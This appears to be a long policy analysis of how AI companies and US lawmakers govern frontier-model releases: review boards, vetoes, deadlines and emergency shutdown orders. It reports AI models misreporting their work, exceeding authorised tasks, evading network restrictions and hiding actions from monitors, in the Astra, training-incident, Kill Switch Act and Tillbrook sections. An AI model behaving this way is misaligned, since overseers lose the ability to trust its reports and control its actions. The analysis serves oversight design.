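OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, and its Appendix B describes the review procedure. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the test results and can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".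 OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms. In the ranking above, the group has only the power to advise.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of OpenAI's board, has more power. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Two months later, the *Preparedness Framework* let the committee review decisions and demand reports, and gave the full board the power to reverse a decision.

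The committee's position became stronger when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this only after OpenAI accepted conditions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions. It ranks as most important the requirement that the new company's directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Under the Delaware attorney general's statement, the committee can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

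On paper, that is close to a final veto. The Foundation's board could still weaken it by choosing compliant members, but it could not abolish the power without breaking commitments to two state governments. The committee is also partly separate from the business. The OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee in September 2026, but made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a university professor.

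The committee can halt only what it knows about. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. If management chooses which determinations these bodies see, the trigger for review is poor. It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports.

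OpenAI's framework also contains an automatic stop. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cyberattacks, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August it paused some work on a model called Astra that might have reached that level, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. Two days later the company began releasing Astra with stronger safeguards, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The rule slowed the work, but OpenAI wrote the standard that ended the halt. Tillbrook should have its board approve any such standard. OpenAI's procedure may soon change, because Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the whole framework.

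**Anthropic.** Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided together whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because the decision was joint, either of them could presumably have said no. That gave the officer more power than OpenAI's advisory group has, though the officer was still part of management.

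The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of the company's directors and are meant to eventually elect a majority. It can't hold a release itself. If the trustees object to one, they have to persuade the directors or elect different ones, which would usually take too long to affect that release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

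Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Once a model reaches one, the company can make it generally available only after an appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. This amounts to a clearance rule, which is stricter than OpenAI's advisory step. The 2025 version named several internal councils that might make this decision, but the framework doesn't specify who sits on them, which one decides in a particular case or whether a senior executive can overrule them.

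**Amazon.** Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from 2025, the team that tests a model reports any dangerous result to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice president whose team built the model. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to deploy the model. The framework bars public release of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but it gives no separate body the power to enforce that rule.

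These gaps are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On risk governance, the median score was 20%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 75%, so most could improve by adopting practices already in use. The paper found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

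Some of these promises now have legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework says only that the company "may consider pausing," the company can hardly violate that promise by not pausing.

### Anthropic's 2026 change to its pause commitment

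In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with a new version built around public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

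The old promise depended on whether Anthropic's own safeguards were ready. The new one also depends on how far behind its competitors are, which is harder to check because companies keep their unreleased models secret. If two companies adopt the same rule and are about equally advanced, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if both believe their models are dangerous. The rule therefore restrains companies least in a close race, when they are under the most pressure to cut corners.

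A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may take the lead and the public may be no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this point about pausing alone. A company is also more honest if it withdraws a promise it expects to break under pressure.

OpenAI has a narrower exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if:

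- it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did;
- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it announces the change publicly; and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

This exception applies only if a rival has released something, so an outsider has some chance of checking that it did. But Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to one another, their standards can fall together. Tillbrook could allow an exception for competition but let only the board invoke it.

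### The GPT-4 trial in India

A company can bypass a review body even when that body must approve every major release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve major deployments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used GPT-4, then unreleased, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 but later confirmed Kokotajlo's account.

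Keach Hagey recounts in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that one of the company's directors heard about this from an employee. The directors did not learn of it through the safety board.

The trial was small, and there are no reports that it caused serious harm. It still exposed two faults that could have mattered more with a dangerous model. Microsoft already had a working copy, so no technical barrier stopped it from going ahead. The joint board also had no way to detect a deployment that nobody had submitted to it.

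Tillbrook can fix the first fault by building the board's approval into its release system, so that its servers can't offer a model to customers without a code that only the board holds. This won't work on a partner's servers, so the company should either give partners a copy only after the board has approved their use of it, or keep the model on its own machines. To detect unapproved releases, the board's staff can compare the models running each week with the list of approvals.

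### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that it had not quite met the company's standard.

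It isn't publicly known who made the decision. The press reports attribute it to OpenAI as a whole. One of them, Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, relays confirmation from the broadcaster CNBC. When OpenAI mentioned the model again in November, it wrote only that "we" were holding it back. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or his delegate would make the decision. But going beyond an authorised task is not itself one of the three kinds of danger the framework tracks, so OpenAI may have used a different procedure.

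The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release over safety. The company announced it the day before its annual developers' conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. But it had introduced two other models the week before and promised more soon, so it still had something to sell.

It is much weaker evidence about the review bodies, because nobody had to use a veto if management agreed that the model was not ready. The harder test is when the chief executive wants to release a model and the committee refuses, and there is no public record of that happening at OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but objects that a private company should not be making it.

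OpenAI could settle the question by publishing who recommended the hold, who decided and whether anyone disagreed. This would not reveal how to misuse the model.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon did not sign.

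Each company agreed to four layers of control, in wording published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
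- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work; and
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the controls, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The committee's last duty, to make sure problems are fixed, goes beyond advice and gives it a reason to keep asking until they are. But the accord gives it no express power to hold a release in the meantime, so a company could put a model on sale and fix it later. The four commitments also don't define independence, so it is unclear whether a director with a large shareholding could serve.

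The auditor examines whether the controls operate as the company intends, so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could receive equally good reports after very different examinations. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could make the examinations more alike, and the text suggests that the steps might one day become law.

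The Associated Press reported that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Neither step gives a company's board committee the power to stop a release.

The accord adds little at board level for OpenAI, whose committee can already halt a release. It requires more of a company with no such committee. Tillbrook could comply by naming three directors and hiring an auditor, without changing its chief executive's power over releases.

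### Whether an unused veto works

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They would rather a company admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its process. But a veto can change what people propose even when it isn't used. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of American presidents, found that Congress often makes concessions when a president threatens a veto. Meta's Oversight Board has a similar effect when Meta reverses a decision after the Board selects the case.

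Suppose Tillbrook's chief executive values a public release at 10, a release to selected partners at 6 and no release at 0. The board would approve the partner release but veto the public one. If she is certain that the veto would hold, she proposes the partner release and the board approves it, so the board prevents a public release without having to use its veto.

If she thinks the veto would hold only with probability q, proposing the public release is worth 10 × (1 − q) to her. She chooses the partner release only if

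6 > 10 × (1 − q), or q > 0.4.

If she thinks the board's veto has a 30% chance of holding, the board would not change her proposal. The board deters her even less if she can try for the public release and fall back on the partner release after a veto. If the wait reduces the value of the partner release from 6 to 5, trying for the public release is worth 10 × (1 − q) + 5 × q, so she gives up on it only if q is above 0.8.

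An unused veto can therefore work, but only if the people subject to it believe it will hold. American presidents veto bills often enough for Congress to take their threats seriously. A new board has no such record, and in the India trial people bypassed a board that had the right of approval.

The number of stops can't show whether the board is doing its job. In the earlier example, the independent reviewer stopped about 10 of every 100 proposed models, most of them good. At that rate, the chance of no stops in 30 proposals would be about 4%. Three years without a stop at Tillbrook would therefore suggest that something had changed, but either the company could have become more careful or the board could have stopped looking. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed. Tillbrook can do this by keeping the first version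 of each release proposal, the board's questions and the final version. The chief executive could inflate the count by asking for too much at first and then giving way, so someone outside the release team should judge whether the changes mattered.

Rehearsals can directly test a review body's power to stop a deployment. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and favored continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts don't show whether managers would obey an order to stop.

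After a model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post. OpenAI also built a "control room" that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. This is strong evidence that OpenAI can stop its models when management wants to, but it doesn't show that a committee could make management stop them.

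Tillbrook could rehearse its board's veto twice a year, using a harmless model that has already passed review:

1. The board orders a hold without warning the release team.
2. The chief executive, who knows about the drill, tells the team to release the model anyway.
3. An outside observer records whether anyone objects, whether the servers refuse and how long the hold takes to reach them.
4. An engineer tries to release the model by another route, such as a partner's account.
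5. The board publishes the result and repeats any part that failed within a month.

If the model gets out, the company has discovered the fault with a model that was safe to release.

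## Setting deadlines and emergency powers

One of Tillbrook's two new rules lets the board hold a release on listed grounds, but the hold ends after 30 days and the model goes out. The other, the clearance rule, gives the board no deadline, so the board can block a release by never answering.

A good rule sets a deadline and specifies what happens if the board misses it. The rule can allow the deployment, block it, or give the board more time.

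### What silence should mean

If the company may release the model when the board hasn't decided by the deadline, it gains by slowing the board down. Suppose the board has 30 days to decide and needs 20 of them to read the test logs. The company can hand over the logs on day 25 and release the model five days later.

If a review board's silence at the deadline counts as refusal, the company will hand over its logs on the first day. But the board can then stop a model without giving a reason, or because it is short of staff.

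Giving the board more time avoids both problems but delays the decision. A board that can extend its deadline any number of times can block a model without ever defending a refusal, so the rule should allow a single extension of fixed length.

The earlier calculations, in which an independent reviewer turned a net loss of 58 into a gain of 52, give a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose she fails to finish a fifth of her reviews on time. In the middle column below, the late cases are a random fifth of all cases. In the last column, the company stalls on models it privately doubts, so the late cases include half of the bad models but only a fifth of the good ones. An extension lasts two months and reduces a good model's benefit by a sixth.

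| If the reviewer is late | Late at random | Company stalls on doubtful models |
|---|---|---|
| The model goes out | +30 | −6 |
| The model stays in | +41 | +50 |
| The reviewer gets two more months | +49 | +49 |

The extension gives the same result in both columns because the reviewer eventually examines every model. The +50 for refusal is too high, since a company that gained nothing by stalling would stop. The ranking also depends on how much harm a bad release does. If it does only 20 times as much harm as a good release does good, and the late cases are random, automatic release and an extension score almost the same, about +72 and +73, while refusal falls to +60.

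### Merger waiting periods

Under American merger law, companies that are slow to give regulators documents delay their own merger. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then, in most cases, wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, they can complete the deal. But during those 30 days, an agency can demand more documents, which is called a second request. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied.

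When that second period ends, the companies may close the deal unless the agency persuades a court to block it. The agencies make second requests in only about 2% or 3% of notified deals, so nearly all mergers go ahead without any response from the agencies. In difficult cases, companies often sign an agreement to wait longer because they would rather negotiate than face a lawsuit.

The agencies' silence doesn't make a merger lawful, and they can still sue afterwards. In August 2021, when a surge of filings overwhelmed its staff, the FTC began warning companies by letter that its investigations were still open and that they would close their deals at their own risk. But a late challenge is a poor substitute for a timely one. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued to undo the purchase in 2020, and lost at trial in November 2025.

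This arrangement could suit a hosted model, which a company can withdraw more easily than it can undo a merger, but it would not suit published weights, which nobody can recall. A merger agency can also compel companies to produce documents, and a reviewer without that power can't easily tell when a file is complete.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline can affect decisions even when missing it has no automatic consequence. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and the FDA works to target dates, originally 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one. A drug is not automatically approved if the FDA misses the date, but the agency has a strong reason to be punctual because Congress has to renew the fees every five years.

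Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that after the law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadline. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds for last-minute approvals, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
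| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs run into these problems, so the true effect could be modest. FDA officials also disputed the data in a letter to the same journal, arguing that the agency's own records did not support the safety result. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found the bunching and the later safety problems, and suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

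Later work supports a smaller effect. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems emerged after approval for about a third of them. The rate of these problems was 1.9 times as high among medicines approved close to a deadline as among the others.

This evidence doesn't prove that haste caused the harm, because difficult drugs take longer to review and would cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed. Downing and colleagues found fewer problems among medicines that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, as this explanation would predict. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) offers a better test. Approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and drugs approved at those times have more reported adverse effects. These dates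 have little to do with how hard a drug is to assess, so rushing is the more likely cause of this pattern.

Deadlines may still be worth having. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000. An AI reviewer can't assume the same balance of benefit and harm, since one bad release might do far more damage than one bad drug. It should at least record how close to the deadline it made each decision and check whether the last-minute ones turn out worse. Tillbrook makes too few releases to learn much from this, but a national evaluator might.

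### Release when the government's evaluator is late

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would carry it out. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints" caused it to miss a deadline set by law, the developer could deploy without penalty.

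Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. She would rather match the agency's funding to its workload or give it a time-limited extension. If five developers each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI could finish only two evaluations before the deadline, the other three models would be released unevaluated. A developer that expected a queue might submit in that month on purpose.

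CAISI's funding makes this a practical worry. Sexton puts the agency's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks that even with roughly $100 million, the agency would struggle to match industry pay and set up secure computing for classified work.

The proposal has a reasonable defence. OpenAI would make evaluation compulsory only after CAISI had enough staff and expertise, and the deadline would prevent an understaffed office from blocking a release through delay. Khan accepts that there is value in not letting a single government censor stand between a company and its release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would lose a warning and a record of how the company responded, but CAISI could not have stopped the release even if it had finished on time.

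The wording is still too generous, because "other constraints" might include documents that the developer itself supplied late. Congress could adopt the merger rule, which starts the review period only when the file is complete. The same applies to any fixed review window, including the 30-day access period in Executive Order 14409. A missed deadline would matter more under Anthropic's competing proposal, which Khan also describes, because the government would lose the power that proposal gives it to block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

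Tillbrook could combine these ideas in one rule:

> The board must name any missing record within five days of the company's submission and decide within 30 days of receiving every required record. It may extend the decision deadline once, by 30 days, with written reasons. If the board has still not decided by then, the company may give hosted access to up to 50 vetted partners but must not publish the weights.

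The five-day limit stops the board from discovering on day 29 that a file was incomplete. The partner release limits what the company loses if the board is late, and the company can still withdraw access if the board later finds a problem.

### Three designs for an emergency order

Someone may discover that a model is dangerous when it is already in use, and officials may then have only hours to act. A law has to specify whether the government can order a halt to the deployment before proving its case, and who must act to keep the order in force.

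The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the government order first. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after deciding that one of these incidents had occurred:

- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
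- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Several of these require no actual harm, and the last could cover minor misbehaviour. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The bill contains no expiry date and no test for switching the system back on.

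The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But the bill doesn't limit "other structured testing" to controlled environments. Congress should close this gap by covering any test that affects an outside system.

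*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require the government to go to court to keep an emergency order in force. A senior official could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release, or to recall a model already in service. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If the government had asked, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period, whose length the blueprint leaves open. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

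The FRONTIER Act, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, falls between these two. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, that means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also come from a listed cause, such as help with weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control.

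The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and lasting at most 45 days. She would normally have to warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing. The department would then have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would need a full written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

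The FRONTIER Act would let the government act without going to court, as the Kill Switch Act would, and would make the order lapse if officials did nothing, as ARI's blueprint would. It would also keep the company out of court for longer than either, except for constitutional claims. Until the Secretary issued a final order, which could take up to 45 days, the company could raise other objections only with the department that had shut down its model.

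The Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage improvised orders, but an official could try to avoid the limit by citing another reason, such as export control.

### A dated timeline for Tillbrook

Suppose all three designs are law. Tillbrook's model for finding software flaws is publicly available when staff learn that it has hidden some of its actions from the company's monitors. Officials have strong reason to fear that it will attack power companies on a scale that meets every threshold above. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, the government orders Tillbrook to switch the model off.

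In the table, both sides use all the time they have, except that the Commerce Department issues its final order a day early, on 14 April. For the period that ARI leaves open, the table assumes 14 days from the government's request to the court.

| | Kill Switch Act | ARI blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order takes effect | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Who must act next | Tillbrook, by 3 March | Government, by 4 March | Tillbrook, by 11 March |
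| Who must answer | Homeland Security, by 8 March | The court, by 18 March | Commerce, by 10 April |
| If nobody answers | Order continues | Order lapses on 18 March | Order lapses on 15 April |
| When Tillbrook can sue | Until 30 April | The government has already gone to court | From 14 April |
| When a successful order ends | No date | No date given | 13 July, unless renewed |

Suppose next that Tillbrook repairs the model on 20 March. Under the Kill Switch Act, its 48 hours to ask for reconsideration have passed, and it has no other formal way to ask the department for permission to restart. It would have to persuade the Secretary informally or convince the appeals court that the order was unlawful, which is a different question from whether the model is now safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could apply to have the order lifted and should get an answer by 3 April. Under ARI's blueprint,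 if the court had granted the government's request, Tillbrook could tell the court about the repair, but the blueprint includes no procedure for this.

ARI's design does the least damage if the alarm was false, because the model could be back within 17 days. It is also the easiest for a dangerous model's developer to exploit. The government would have to prove its case from records that Tillbrook holds, and if Tillbrook delivered them slowly, the court might run out of time. Congress could fix this by pausing the court's deadline while Tillbrook owed evidence. A 72-hour limit might also make cautious officials wait to gather evidence before giving the order, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

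### Why a short order needs less evidence

The break-even calculation helps explain why a provisional order can rest on weaker evidence than a lasting one. On its figures, a loss of 99 against a benefit of 1, stopping a model for good is right only when the risk is above 1%. A temporary stop costs much less. Suppose the model's benefit is spread evenly over a year. A false alarm that lasts 17 days then loses about 0.047, and the stop is worthwhile if

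p × 99 > (1 − p) × 0.047,

which means a risk above about 0.05%. For 45 days, the figure is about 0.12%. The calculation assumes that investigators learn the truth before the order ends and that the stop comes in time to prevent the harm.

If an emergency order has no end date, the government can keep it in force indefinitely with only enough evidence to justify a short one. The Kill Switch Act has this fault. It requires orders to be proportionate, so a court might limit one that dragged on, but only if the company sued within 60 days.

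### Expiry and restart

An expiry date is another deadline after which the model is released if officials do nothing. If Commerce Department staff were overwhelmed on 13 July, Tillbrook's model could return to full public use even though no one had examined the repair. Renewal guards against this only if officials start work early enough to make a new finding.

Restart conditions reduce the problem by telling the company what it must prove. Each order under the FRONTIER Act would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any possible repair. The Secretary would have to lift the order once those criteria were met or the imminent risk had gone, and answer each application from the company within 14 days. The Act makes no provision for a missed deadline, so the order would presumably continue until it lapsed. Congress could provide for unanswered applications to go straight to a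 judge.

Sexton also wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. His larger complaint about the FRONTIER Act is that it never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. The Act's emergency power would deal with a model that somebody had already found dangerous, and would do little once thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

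A single member of Tillbrook's board should be able to order a model in use stopped within hours, and the full board should vote on the order within three days. If the vote fails or nobody calls one, the order should lapse. A confirmed order should last 30 days and name the test that the repaired model must pass. If the board has neither renewed nor lifted it by then, the model should return only to the 50 vetted partners, and the board should have to decide before the public gets it back.

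### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch in principle and hoped for some AI legislation in that session, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

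The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, may still change. The July text would block new state duties on developers in several areas. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, published an outline of a version that would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. She had not yet published the revised bill, so its emergency provisions could change too. ARI's blueprint is a proposal without statutory text, and its whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

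Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when new members take office, will lapse. The sponsors could reintroduce their bills, and Lieu would be well placed to do so because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

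## Judging the United States review of frontier models since June 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills, so federal review of frontier models relies on agreements with companies, an executive order and an older export-control law. In June 2026 officials used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. By early December the rules that developers are supposed to follow had still not been published.

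### Testing before the June order

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, began testing frontier models in 2024, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it evaluate their models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and CAISI reported more than 40 completed assessments, some of them on unreleased models. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes these agreements as a working civilian review in public view.

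CAISI could test models but had no power to stop a release. The agreements also left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners. The White House then drafted an executive order, but cancelled the signing ceremony hours before the start after technology leaders objected. It also cut the proposed period of government access from 90 days to 30.

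### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials which models count as "covered frontier models".
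3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. It also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, a term the order never defines. Press reports often described the period as a review before public release. Suppose Tillbrook gives the NSA its flaw-finding model on 1 March and lets partners use it from 31 March. The order has no rule on when Tillbrook may open the model to the public, so Tillbrook could do so the same day.

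### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Soon after its launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. He ordered the company not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

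The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two export-control powers that Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence. The Harvard Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether a model's reply to a foreigner counts as an export. Whether Anthropic could have challenged the order in court is a separate question.

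Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow way round the safeguards, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other companies' models could find the same flaws without any such workaround. It also said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the United States government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups. If so, a developer could take part in government testing and still have access to its model suspended soon after release.

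Lutnick lifted the controls on the models in stages. On 26 June he let organisations listed in an annex use Mythos 5 without a licence. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

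In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes these terms from Lutnick's letter. 9to5Google reported that Anthropic also worked with the government on a stricter filter, which sometimes sends routine programming work to an older model.

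Members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public about its decision as the statute required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

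### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to give the public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It instead released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

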